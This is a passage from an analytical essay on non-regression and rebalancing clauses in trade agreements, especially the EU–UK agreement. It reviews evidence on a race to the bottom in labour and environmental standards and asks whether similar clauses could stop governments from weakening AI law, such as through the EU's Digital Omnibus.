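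If the EU proved the full saving, it could justify a tariff of about 4%, or €20 a tonne. A 10% tariff would more than remove the advantage, so it would be hard to call strictly necessary. A tariff on whisky would also be hard to call strictly necessary, because it would put pressure on the British government without affecting the price of bottles.

A 4% tariff on 250,000 tonnes would cost at most €5 million a year. The British factories save €20 million a year if they switch off all their filters, because they also save on the 750,000 tonnes they sell elsewhere. The industry would therefore still gain from the rule change. The tariff would not clean the air or help EU factories whose bottles compete with cheaper local ones in Britain.

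British companies could face the same tariff even if the UK relaxed none of its rules. Suppose neither side required filters in 2020, and in 2028 the EU makes them compulsory, which costs its factories €20 a tonne. The UK leaves its law alone, so it has not breached Article 391. But the cost gap is the same €20 a tonne, and if EU factories start to lose orders, the EU could seek the same 4% tariff. For the EU, the tariff would let it clean up its industry without losing business to a neighbour that had not.

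### A review that can end the trade deal

The most serious consequence of rebalancing may be a review of the trade part of the agreement, to see whether it still provides "an appropriate balance of rights and obligations". Either side has been able to request a review at any time since 2025, four years after the agreement came into force. A review can start earlier if the parties have often taken rebalancing measures, or if a measure with a material impact has applied for 12 months.

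If a party thinks after the review that the agreement needs changes, the two sides must use their best endeavours to negotiate them. If they have not concluded an amending agreement after a year of negotiations, either may end the trade part on three months' notice. The road transport part would end with it, and so would the aviation part unless the parties agreed to add level-playing-field rules to it.

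In the bottle example, the British government would not worry much about a 4% tariff, but it might worry that a series of such disputes could lead to tariffs on nearly everything. The EU would then lose its own tariff-free access to the British market, so its threat is more credible if the UK departs from EU standards across the economy than if it changes one rule about furnaces.

### The strikes law

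The UK's Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act of July 2023, since repealed, shows how both routes might work on a real law. The Act let ministers set a minimum level of service during strikes in health, fire and rescue, education, transport, border security and the decommissioning of nuclear sites. Employers could then issue work notices naming the staff who had to work.

At an October 2023 meeting of the committee that oversees the level-playing-field rules, the EU expressed concern that the Act might breach Article 387. The UK replied that the Act complied with the agreement and had no impact on trade or investment. A cut in workers' rights is a breach only if it affects trade or investment, so the UK did not have to defend the Act as good labour policy.

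The EU could probably have shown that the Act reduced protection. The right to strike is weaker if employers can require some strikers to work, and British employers did not have this power at the end of 2020. An effect on trade would have been much harder to show, because services such as fire brigades and state schools do not compete across borders.

The EU might have argued that the benefit reached other companies. A manufacturer whose parts travel by rail, or whose staff commute by train, loses less money if some trains run during a strike. The United States made a similar argument about Guatemala's port but failed to prove it. The argument would also be awkward for the EU, because a minimum service at the border helps its own exporters get goods into Britain.

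Timing was another difficulty, because employers had issued no work notices. A panel that looked for money a company had actually saved, as the Guatemala panel mostly did, would have found none. If the panel looked at the conditions of competition instead, the power to issue notices might have mattered, since a union has less to bargain with when it knows an employer can break a strike. Under older WTO rulings, a government could challenge a law that required a breach, but it could challenge a law that only allowed officials to commit a breach once they had done so. Later rulings have blurred this distinction, so the lack of notices would have weakened the EU's case without necessarily defeating it.

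Rebalancing would probably have been even harder. The EU would have needed reliable evidence of a material impact, and a claim that fewer rail strikes might one day help British exporters sounds like the "conjecture" that Article 411 rules out. The EU may also have lacked a clear standard to compare the Act with, because its treaties exclude the right to strike from its powers over social policy, so strike law differs between member states. If a tribunal counted only the protection common to all of them, as the labour chapter does, the EU would have had trouble identifying a European standard from which the UK had diverged.

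Even a successful complaint might have changed little. If the EU had proved that the Act gave British exporters an advantage worth €2 million a year, it could have suspended trade benefits worth about that much. The UK could have accepted the loss and kept the law for hospitals, schools and fire stations. Trade would have become slightly less free, and the workers would have been no better off. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised to repeal the Act, so the repeal doesn't show that Article 387 worked.

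### Would anyone be deterred?

Commentators disagree about what these provisions achieve. *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* describes Article 411 as a potentially powerful new trade remedy that covers investment as well as trade. Ortino finds the agreement useful to workers despite significant limitations. Collins concludes that the system may apply only to the most egregious situations, or may be largely symbolic, letting the two sides affirm their independence and their shared values.

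Article 411 has some deterrent value because it is quick, it doesn't require proof of a breach, and a government could threaten to use it while a bill is still before parliament. The EU has also passed legislation that lets the Commission adopt the unilateral measures set out in the agreement, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)127* (2024). But both routes limit the response to the harm or the advantage, so a government that weakens a rule risks losing roughly what its exporters gained in the other side's market, and only if the other side can prove its case. The only stronger threat is to the whole trade deal, and governments would hesitate to use it over a single rule.

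Critics also fear that the provisions could too easily be used for protectionism. An industry that has lost customers for ordinary reasons, such as old machinery or poor design, could blame lighter regulation abroad and ask for a tariff. *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* argues that the whole idea is a mistake and raises the possibility that other agreements will copy it and a wave of litigation will follow. It also acknowledges that the main safeguard, which allows independent arbitrators to examine a measure before it takes effect, could seriously limit the provisions' use. This safeguard is weaker for subsidies. Collins explains that a separate article lets a party respond to a harmful subsidy before any arbitrator has ruled.

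The record so far supports Collins more than those who expected many cases. As of early December 2026, neither side is known to have used the panel procedure for a non-regression complaint or taken a rebalancing measure. The threat of such action may have worked, though a simpler explanation is that the UK has done little to provoke a case. *UK-EU SPS Agreement*, from Britain's environment and food ministry (Defra), describes the divergence in food and agricultural law since Brexit as minor or minimal in many cases.

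The two sides have still gone to arbitration. The UK Government's *Trade and Cooperation Agreement implementation report, 2023-2024* (2025) describes a case that the EU brought in April 2024, under the agreement's general dispute procedure, after the UK closed its part of the North Sea to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat. The dispute was over an environmental measure that was too strict for the EU's fishing fleet, not one that was too weak. In May 2025 the tribunal rejected most of the EU's claims but found a procedural fault in the decision to close English waters.

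The EU has mainly used the level-playing-field rules to raise objections in meetings. Besides raising the strikes law, it expressed concern in March 2023 about a British bill on the EU laws that the UK had kept after Brexit, according to the same report. Such conversations may influence a government while it is still drafting a law, but the published record does not show whether these did.

### The reset of 2025 and 2026

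According to *The 2026 review of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (Fella, 2026), the agreement requires a general review of its operation every five years. This review is separate from the one under Article 411 and gives neither side a special right to end the trade part. The first was due in 2026. In February, the two sides agreed that the agreement was broadly functioning as expected and that commitments from a 2025 summit had substantially completed the review (UK Government, 2026). In the *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the EU, 2026), issued after a second summit on 20 November, their leaders said that the agreement "functions effectively", though some barriers needed more work. The review did not change Articles 387, 391 or 411.

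The reset negotiations, which began after the 2025 summit, are making larger changes. Peers (2026), in *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations*, writes that the new treaties bring back dynamic alignment, which the previous British government had rejected. The UK will again have to follow certain EU laws as they change, and the EU's Court of Justice may have a role in interpreting them.

Food and farming are the clearest example. The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* (2026) reports that negotiators have finished an agreement on animal and plant health that will remove most certificates and checks on these goods, and that they expect it to apply from 1 March 2028. According to Defra, the UK will align with EU law on food safety, labelling, organic products, pesticides and biocides, though some exceptions were still under negotiation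 when Defra published its list in March. If the EU bans a pesticide in 2029, British farmers will normally have to stop using it too. Under Article 411 alone, the UK could have kept allowing it, and the EU could have responded only after proving a material impact on trade.

Carbon prices are the other example. The two sides have also finished negotiations to link their emissions trading systems, which require polluters to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. The Brussels Times reports that each side will recognise the other's allowances and exempt the other's goods from its carbon border levy, and that they aim to start in 2028. A carbon border levy resembles rebalancing because it charges imports for the difference in carbon costs, but it applies to every shipment it covers, without proof that the difference has affected trade. Once companies on both sides can buy the same allowances,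 that difference should largely disappear.

In these fields, the reset requires the UK to keep up with EU rules, instead of letting it diverge at the risk of rebalancing measures. This protects EU producers more than Article 411 does, because it prevents a gap in standards instead of partly compensating for it afterwards. In return, the UK gets fewer border checks, but it has to adopt rules it cannot vote on. The two sides have not yet published the treaties, so the exceptions and the penalties for falling behind are still unclear.

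The reset does not align labour law. If the EU gives its workers new rights and the UK does not, the EU's only remedy under the agreement still requires proof of a material impact on trade or investment. Peers notes that the British government has raised the possibility of joining the EU's customs union or internal market, or of rejoining the EU. If the UK rejoined, EU labour law would bind it directly, and the EU would no longer need Article 411 to deal with British competition.

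## Do countries race to the bottom, and do these clauses stop them?

Countries A and B raced to the bottom because their factories were mobile enough that each country could gain by weakening protection. Economists have tried to find out how often this happens by measuring whether companies move towards weaker protection and whether governments weaken protection after their rivals do. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) point out in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* that governments could race even if investors ignored labour standards, because politicians need only believe that investors care. There is much less evidence on whether treaty clauses restrain governments.

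### Does weaker protection attract companies?

In 1993 the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon, France, to Cambuslang, Scotland. Britain was advertising its flexible rules on hiring and firing, and a Hoover executive cited France's higher non-wage labour costs as a factor. The French government complained of "social dumping". Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, tested whether such moves fit a general pattern.

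Olney followed 26 OECD countries, most of them rich, from 1985 to 2007. The study used an OECD index from 0 to 6 for how strictly each country's law limited dismissals and temporary contracts, and measured investment by the sales of US companies' foreign subsidiaries. When a country cut its index by 1%, those sales rose by 0.2% in the simplest estimate, and by about 0.5% in estimates meant to rule out reverse causation. Sales back to the United States rose more, by 0.8% in the simplest estimate. A subsidiary that exports to America has a much wider choice of location than one that serves French customers, which has to be in or near France. Labour-intensive industries such as machinery also responded strongly, while food and chemicals did not respond. One would expect these differences if labour law was the cause, so they make the result more believable.

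The effect is modest. The average index fell by about 17% over the period, from 2.45 to 2.04. On Olney's estimates, subsidiaries' sales would rise by between 3% and 10% in a country that loosened its law by that much while others left theirs unchanged. If all countries loosened their laws together, much of the gain would probably cancel out, as it did for A and B.

Several older studies found the opposite, that countries with higher labour standards attract more foreign investment. But they compared different countries at a single point in time. A country with strong unions may also have good roads, reliable courts and educated workers, and investors may come for those. Olney compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of such lasting differences. This is better evidence for the countries it covers, but it does not cover most of the developing world.

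Strict rules can also discourage companies from leaving. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Dewit, Görg and Montagna, 2003) found that companies avoid investing where employment protection is stricter than at home, but that strict protection at home also discourages them from investing abroad. This is probably because closing a plant is expensive where dismissing workers is expensive. A government that loosens its dismissal law may therefore attract some new plants but also make it easier for existing ones to leave.

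In its study before NAFTA, the Bush administration expected polluting companies to relocate to "pollution havens" with lax rules in only a handful of industries. The risk is greatest in industries that both pollute heavily and can move easily. A cement plant may spend a lot on filters, but cement is heavy and expensive to ship, so the plant has to stay fairly close to its customers. A workshop that sews shirts could move easily, but it would gain little because it has little pollution to clean up.

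### Do governments follow each other down?

Davies and Vadlamannati studied labour rights in 148 mainly developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They used an index that covers 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the right to join a union, bargain and strike, and scores a country's laws and practices separately. They estimated how each country's score moved with the average score of all the others, giving more weight to larger economies.

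If all other countries' labor standards scores fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere lowered its score by 3.8%. The response was strongest, at 5.1%, among countries whose standards were already low. In countries with higher standards, only practices responded, by 0.8%. Latin America fitted the general pattern, but Europe showed no significant response. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries and again reports the strongest competition among developing countries with weak standards.

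Olney ran a similar test on employment protection law in the OECD countries and found a much larger response. When rivals cut their protection by 1%, a country cut its own by between 1.1% and 2.9%, depending on the method. These figures are hard to take literally, because if every government answered a 1% cut with a bigger one, the cuts would keep growing and protection would soon collapse. Instead, average protection fell by 17% in 22 years, and France and New Zealand tightened their laws.

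A common trend may explain part of the response in both studies. If governments across the world had loosened their labour laws in the 1990s on the same economic advice, each country's protection would have fallen along with its rivals' even without competition. The usual solution is to subtract the change common to all countries in each year, but when the researchers did this, the estimated response turned negative.

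They regard the negative result as an artefact, and simple arithmetic supports this. If three countries score 10, 20 and 30, their rivals' averages are 25, 20 and 15. The highest-scoring country has the lowest rivals' average merely because its own score is excluded. Once the yearly changes are removed, little besides this pattern is left to measure. Olney therefore allowed for five-year and ten-year periods instead, and in some estimates used only the changes in rivals' laws that followed from those rivals' own politics and union membership. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that countries with high and low standards had similar downward trends but responded differently. These are reasonable precautions, but they do not rule out a shared cause that affected some countries more than others.

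Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom*, found no evidence of a race to the bottom in labour practices. The study covered most of the world's states over nearly three decades. It focused on what happens when labour protections deteriorate in a country's close competitors, meaning countries whose companies export similar products, and gave more weight to competitors that export a lot.

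This seriously challenges the idea of a race driven by exports. Davies and Vadlamannati assumed that governments pay most attention to large economies, whether or not their countries sell the same things. If Bangladesh and Vietnam were cutting labour rights to win clothing orders from each other, a measure based on actual export competition should have been more likely to detect it than one based on economic size. But governments might still compete for investment, which Koenig-Archibugi's measure does not capture. On the present evidence, a limited race for investment seems more likely than a general race for export markets.

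Davies and Vadlamannati report that earlier studies of environmental rules tend to find evidence consistent with a race to the bottom. Many of those studies covered only rich countries or U.S. states, and a company can move between states without crossing a customs border, so their findings may have little bearing on Mexico in 1992.

### Written law and enforcement

Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries responded to falling labour standards elsewhere mainly in their practices. With their preferred weights, a country's practices worsened by about 3% after a typical fall elsewhere, while its laws did not change significantly. They suggest that governments keep respectable laws to avoid criticism abroad and compete by ignoring violations. Countries that had ratified two core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) also had better laws but worse practices.

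The practice score depends on recorded violations, so it can fall because unions have become better at reporting abuses. Davies and Vadlamannati considered this but thought it unlikely to explain the whole fall, because laws also worsened over the period. Olney's index, which covers only written law, did show a response, perhaps because rich countries mostly enforce their labour laws and so have to change them to compete.

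If developing countries compete mainly by relaxing enforcement, a promise not to weaken the law addresses the smaller part of the problem. The effective-enforcement clause then matters more, although the Guatemala case showed that a breach is hard to prove.

### The California effect

Trade can also push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in California, and once they could build them, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere.

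Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso (2026), in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?*, quote the legal scholar Anu Bradford on when an exporter adopts a single standard. It does so if it cannot divide its production between markets, or if it gains more from uniform production than it could save under laxer rules. Suppose a company sells 80,000 cars in a strict market and 20,000 in a lax one, and cleaner exhausts add €100 to the cost of each car. A dirtier model for the lax market would save €2 million. If a second production line costs €3 million, the company will make all its cars clean. If it sold 50,000 cars in the lax market, the dirtier model would save €5 million, so the company would build the second line.

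The California effect works best for rules about the product itself. California can ban the sale of cars that pollute too much, but its exhaust limits do not affect how the factory treats its workers or where it dumps its paint. Non-regression clauses mostly protect rules about how goods are made, so the California effect does not reach much of what they cover.

Still, there is some evidence that it extends to labour standards. Davies and Vadlamannati cite work by Greenhill and colleagues reporting that better standards spread between countries that trade with each other, but they object that this work did not address the possibility that competition between countries also shapes their standards. A clothing exporter might face pressure from European customers to improve conditions and from a neighbouring country to lower costs, and the result would depend on which pressure was stronger.

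### Do trade agreements change what happens?

The most impressive result for treaty provisions concerns forests. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2021) used satellite estimates of forest loss to study agreements that came into force between 2004 and 2014. Some required governments to prevent deforestation, promote sustainable trade in forest products or protect biodiversity. Governments do not add such provisions at random, so the researchers estimated how likely each agreement was to contain one, given its members and other features, and then matched agreements that had a provision with similar ones that did not.

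The amount of forest lost each year rose by about 23% after agreements without these provisions, but did not rise after agreements with them. Harvested farmland also grew by about 5% without the provisions and did not grow with them, which suggests that they kept farmers from clearing new land. The published version, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024), says the provisions offset almost all of the increase in forest loss.

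The result depends heavily on the matching. In conference slides, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2022) also compare all the agreements without matching, and find neither the rise in forest loss nor the offset. Agreements with forest provisions differ from the rest, and the matching may have corrected for that. But a reader who doubts the matches has little reason to accept the 23%.

These provisions are also quite different from a non-regression clause. The US-Peru agreement, for instance, requires Peru to give an office the authority and staff to investigate breaches of forest law. Farmers can clear land to grow soybeans for a newly opened market without any change in the law, so a ban on weakening the law would not stop them. Abman and colleagues show that a specific duty to protect something can work, but they do not show that a promise not to weaken the law does.

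Labour provisions have improved rights mainly in law rather than in practice. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso studied 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021, measuring the depth of labour provisions by how many subjects each country's most detailed agreements covered. To separate cause from effect, they used the fact that countries are more likely to accept labour provisions when their trading partners have accepted them elsewhere. When agreements had a way to settle disputes, a typical increase in depth raised the index of labour rights in law by 0.59 points, from an average of 8.9. Provisions without dispute settlement had no significant effect.

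They found no significant effect on rights in practice either, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement as large as the one in law, or a decline. Bazillier and Rana (2025), in *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements*, reached similar results by another method. Enforceable clauses led countries to ratify more ILO conventions but did not reduce reported violations. Agreements with permanent bodies for cooperation were associated with fewer violations, mainly where a rich country had signed with a poorer one.

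Francois, Hoekman and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*. They compared developing countries that signed agreements that included environmental, labour or civil rights provisions to countries that signed similar agreements without them. They found few significant effects, most of them for the worse. The one clear improvement was a 5% fall in fine-particle air pollution after EU agreements with unenforceable environmental provisions.

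This may not contradict the forest result, because Francois and colleagues looked at broad categories of provisions. Such categories can group vague promises to cooperate on the environment with precise duties, which can easily hide the effect of the duties. Francois and colleagues also found that some environmental indicators worsened after non-EU agreements with unenforceable provisions, but not after those with enforceable ones. They suggest that enforceability may prevent deterioration, which is the purpose of a non-regression clause. Alternatively, their data may have been too noisy to show deterioration after the agreements with enforceable provisions.

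### The closest test, and what a better one would need

None of these studies isolates non-regression clauses from the provisions around them. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso group promises not to derogate from labour law with 38 other subjects, including duties on child labour and discrimination, in a category called "obligations". Of the 98 agreements with obligations of any kind, 95 also provided for monitoring or cooperation, so statistics cannot show which of these provisions had the effect.

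*Can RTA Labor Provisions Prevent the Deterioration of Domestic Labor Standards?* (Kamata, 2018) comes closest to testing whether labour clauses stop standards from falling. Countries with more or larger partners in agreements without labour clauses tended to have lower statutory minimum wages. Agreements with labour clauses showed no such association. The pattern came mainly from middle-income countries that had signed with rich ones. Employers in these middle-income countries compete on cheap labour, and their governments might well feel pressure to hold the minimum wage down.

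It is too early to credit non-regression clauses with this, because Kamata counted labour clauses of all kinds, and some non-regression clauses, including the USMCA's, barely cover pay. Kamata also found no clear effect on the strictness of employment protection law, where Olney thought countries were racing to the bottom. Kamata's earlier paper, *Labor Clauses in Regional Trade Agreements and Effects on Labor Conditions* (2016), found no evidence that labour clauses improved workers' actual conditions.

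The timing of reforms also makes the effect of these agreements hard to measure. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso describe research by Kim, who found that US trading partners strengthened labour protection mostly before their agreements took effect, in order to qualify. A study that compares the years before and after an agreement took effect would then miss most of the benefit. A non-regression clause might still stop a government from reversing those reforms once it had secured the agreement, but if it did, the data would show no change.

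A better test would take laws that a government had some reason to weaken and compare those the clause covers with those it does not. The USMCA's labour clause, for example, covers union rights everywhere but working hours only in special trade or customs areas. If the clause restrains governments, cuts to union rights should have become rarer since the agreement took effect, relative to cuts in the general rules on working hours. Researchers already have much of the treaty data, for example in the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements (LABPTA) Dataset*, which covers 1990 to 2021. They would also need a dated record of each country's legal changes and the reasons governments gave, and would have to judge whether each change lowered protection.

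### Why have there been so few disputes?

Governments have hardly ever taken each other to a panel over these clauses. Supporters can argue that this shows the clauses work, since a good deterrent rarely has to be used. Critics can reply that the clauses are too hard to breach, or that governments do not want to sue a trading partner. The number of cases cannot show which side is right, but other records could.

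| Why there are few cases | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The clauses deter governments | Ministers drop or change bills after legal advice about the treaty, and they cut covered laws less often than similar uncovered ones |
| The clauses are too weak | Governments go on cutting covered laws, and their partners' lawyers advise that a case would fail, for instance on the trade link |
| Governments are unwilling to sue | Governments go on cutting covered laws, and their partners do nothing even when lawyers expect to win |

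Most of this evidence is in confidential legal advice, though some would appear in parliamentary debates or in complaints from unions and environmental groups that governments declined to take up.

The public evidence counts against deterrence in at least one case, because the rollbacks that Garver lists went ahead despite NAFTA's clause. That clause was weak, but its weakness does not prove that governments would have used a stronger one. The USMCA's clause is stronger, and no government is known to have taken a case to a panel under it either.

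The United States has often used the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which suggests that the design of the procedure matters. But this success may not carry over to non-regression clauses, because a complaint about one factory offends a government less than a complaint about an act of parliament.

Foreign investors are much less reluctant to sue than governments. Mitchell and Munro count dozens of investor claims over cuts to renewable energy schemes. None rested directly on a non-regression clause, probably because the older treaties that investors relied on had none. If investors start to win claims under newer treaties that have such clauses, while governments still bring no cases, that would suggest that governments' reluctance has been a larger obstacle than the clauses' wording. But investors would sue only over cuts that hurt them, and the cuts most likely to start a race to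 the bottom are those that investors like.

### Is it wrong to compete with lower standards?

Many economists object to the idea that lower standards are unfair. Countries trade largely because each can make some things more cheaply than the other, and labour law is one reason why costs differ. A poor country may prefer more jobs to longer holidays. The World Trade Organization's members accepted part of this argument in a 1996 declaration, quoted in Kamata's *Regional Trade Agreements with Labor Clauses* (2014). They agreed that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage developing countries.

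The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objected when Britain was considering a non-regression clause with the EU. It compared demanding identical employment standards to banning most of the advantages that make trade worthwhile, and called the theory of a race to the bottom "completely evidence-free". That was too strong, because Olney, and separately Davies and Vadlamannati, had already found evidence for the theory, although Koenig-Archibugi's later result gives Cato's claim some support.

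A non-regression clause, however, measures each country against its own existing level, so countries can have different standards. If one country guarantees 30 days' notice of dismissal and another 10, both can keep their rules, and the second keeps any advantage it gets from the shorter notice. Similarly, a developing country can keep any advantage it already has from low wages and short holidays.

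The Cato Institute's other argument is harder to answer. Much as Tizzano did with standstill clauses, the institute warns that a government could not cut protection even with good reason, such as new evidence that a law was putting people out of work. The trade link leaves some room for such a change, but a government that wants more jobs usually wants more investment too, and its opponents could quote its statements about investment against it. A clause that protects each country's starting point also constrains countries that started high, without closing the gap that worried NAFTA's critics. The country with 30 days' notice may not cut to 20 to attract a factory, even though its rival lawfully offers 10.

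The objection also depends on whether the existing rules are worth keeping. If the waste-water rule in the A and B example had cost more to follow than the damage it prevented, competition that led both countries to drop it would have left them better off. Olney, who found the race in employment protection, takes no position on whether it is undesirable.

The objection is strongest against rebalancing measures, which the EU–UK agreement allows even if neither side has lowered its standards. A rebalancing tariff charges a country for a difference in standards, which is much closer to what free traders object to than a promise not to lower them.

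## Could countries promise each other not to weaken AI law?

The simplest way to apply non-regression clauses to AI would be to keep governments as the parties and add AI law to the laws they promise not to weaken. Existing clauses cover some AI rules, because a rule about AI can also be a labour or environmental law. But they do not cover the safety duties that some laws impose on developers of the most capable models.

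### Which AI rules the existing clauses cover

The USMCA's labour chapter covers laws directly related to union rights, forced labour, child labour, discrimination at work, and acceptable pay, hours and safety. The EU–UK agreement also covers fair working conditions and the right of staff to be informed and consulted. Akdogan notes that the EU's agreements leave many concepts undefined, so a panel might have to decide what counts as labour law.

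By these definitions, a law that bans hiring software from discriminating by sex is labour law. A rule that a human must review automated dismissals probably is too, at least under the EU–UK agreement. The USMCA's non-derogation article would protect the hiring law throughout the country. It would also protect a limit on software that sets workers' hours, but only in special trade or customs areas.

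The USMCA defines environmental law as law whose primary purpose is to protect the environment, or to prevent danger to human life or health, by controlling pollution or hazardous substances or by protecting wildlife. A limit on exhaust from the gas turbines that power a data centre easily fits this definition. A government that exempted data centres from that limit to attract an AI company would be making the kind of bargain with investors that these clauses were written to prevent.

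A law that makes developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon also protects human life, but not by controlling pollution. Even if a pathogen counts as a hazardous substance, the law regulates the model, and its primary purpose is security. A government could therefore repeal it to attract AI companies without breaching the environmental clause.

The USMCA leaves a further gap in the United States because it covers only acts of Congress and the regulations made under them. Many American AI rules come from the states, including California's SB 53, on the safety of the most capable models. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), but it did not become law. Even if it had, and had overridden a state's ban on discriminatory hiring software, Canada and Mexico could not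 have complained under the non-derogation article.

### What the AI articles in trade agreements require

The first trade agreement to mention AI was one between China and Mauritius in 2019, according to Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*. Tech Policy Press reports that the first trade agreement with a separate article on AI was the 2020 digital economy agreement between Australia and Singapore. It counts 18 agreements with some provision on AI, mostly promises to try to cooperate, exchange information or encourage responsible use. Li and Tanita likewise find that such provisions emphasise recognising AI's importance, developing frameworks for it and cooperating.

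These promises would not stop a government from weakening its law. A country that had promised to endeavour to promote the safe use of AI could repeal its law on testing models, publish a voluntary guideline instead, and say it was still keeping its promise. No trade agreement is known to forbid a party from weakening its AI law.

Some trade rules limit how strict AI law can be. The USMCA's digital trade chapter bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software, although regulators may ask for it in a specific investigation.

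The newest agreement, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement that members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed on 14 November 2026, might go further. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* describes it as legally binding, with common rules on subjects including AI, and reports that it takes effect 180 days after signing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), had predicted that the agreement would require common safeguards for "high-impact" models. But when negotiations ended, ASEAN (2026) listed AI only as an example of the emerging technologies the agreement covers. Even if the agreement did require common safeguards, they would be a minimum, so a member with stricter rules could still weaken its rules to that level.

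A stronger clause could spread quickly if one influential country adopted it. Khorana and Mahate find that a small group of countries writes the templates for AI provisions and most others follow them. But only 2.5% of the world's trade agreements mentioned AI as of January 2025, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025).

### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU has recently loosened its AI law, which makes it possible to test how a non-regression clause would work. The AI Act of 2024 places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Their providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and reliability. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green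 light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment, credit and policing | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
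| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff who work with AI | Employers must ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | They must support its development, but need not guarantee any level |
| Sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, used to detect bias | Only providers of high-risk systems may use it | Providers and users of any AI system may, if strictly necessary |
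| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that generate them | Banned from 2 December 2026, though providers of general tools may rely on adequate safeguards |

The Omnibus did not delay the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. For many AI systems built on these models, the Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties.

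EU institutions gave both economic and practical reasons for the changes. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) opens with the aim of strengthening competitiveness and reducing regulatory burdens, and estimates savings of €297 million to €433 million. When the member states gave their final approval, the minister speaking for them called it a step "towards a more competitive European Union", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the regulation's main stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were late, and companies would struggle to comply without them. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", as quoted in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions media reports that American and European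 technology companies had lobbied for looser rules.

### Would a clause have caught the Omnibus?

Suppose the EU had promised its trading partners not to weaken its AI law, using the wording of its promises on environmental law. A complainant would first have to show that protection had fallen. That would be fairly easy for AI literacy, because employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of it.

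The high-risk duties raise the same problem as the delayed deforestation law, since they had not yet applied when the EU delayed them. But the EU could not say that it had only moved a date, because this delay also exempts more systems. Under the AI Act, a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in October 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable. Now it can keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers indefinitely. Developers revise their products often, so many of these exemptions may be short.

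The EU could reply that its new bans and inspection powers outweigh these losses. If the clause compared protection "overall", as the EU–UK agreement does, a panel might have to weigh a ban on sexual deepfakes against a delay in checks on hiring software, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

Whether a clause covered the Omnibus would also depend on its wording. The Omnibus amended the law instead of exempting anyone from it, so on Akdogan's reading a clause that only forbids a party to "waive or derogate" would not apply. The New Zealand agreement's wording would apply, because it also forbids weakening the law itself.

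The trade link would be the hardest part to prove. Under a purpose test, the complainant could quote the statements about competitiveness, but the missing standards are a convincing domestic reason for the delay. The change to AI literacy would be easier to challenge because the regulation justifies it partly by the burden on smaller businesses, though that does not prove the change was meant to encourage trade or investment.

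An effect on trade would be even harder to prove. The AI Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A Korean company that sells hiring software in Germany gets the same extra time as its German competitors, and a German company that sells only in Korea never had to follow these rules. European exporters that use AI to manage their staff might save a little, but a complainant would have to link that saving to their sales, which the United States failed to do in the case of Guatemala's port.

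A clause like the one in the Korean agreement, which requires both a commercial purpose and an effect on trade, would therefore almost certainly not have covered the Omnibus. Under the New Zealand wording, a complainant would have some chance of winning on AI literacy, though few governments would start a dispute about staff training.

A trading partner might instead rely on the labour clauses that already exist. The delayed rules cover AI used for recruitment, monitoring, task allocation and dismissal (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system, which looks very much like labour protection. But the complainant would still need to show the trade link, and the UK could not complain because the baseline in its agreement is the level of protection in 2020, four years before the AI Act.

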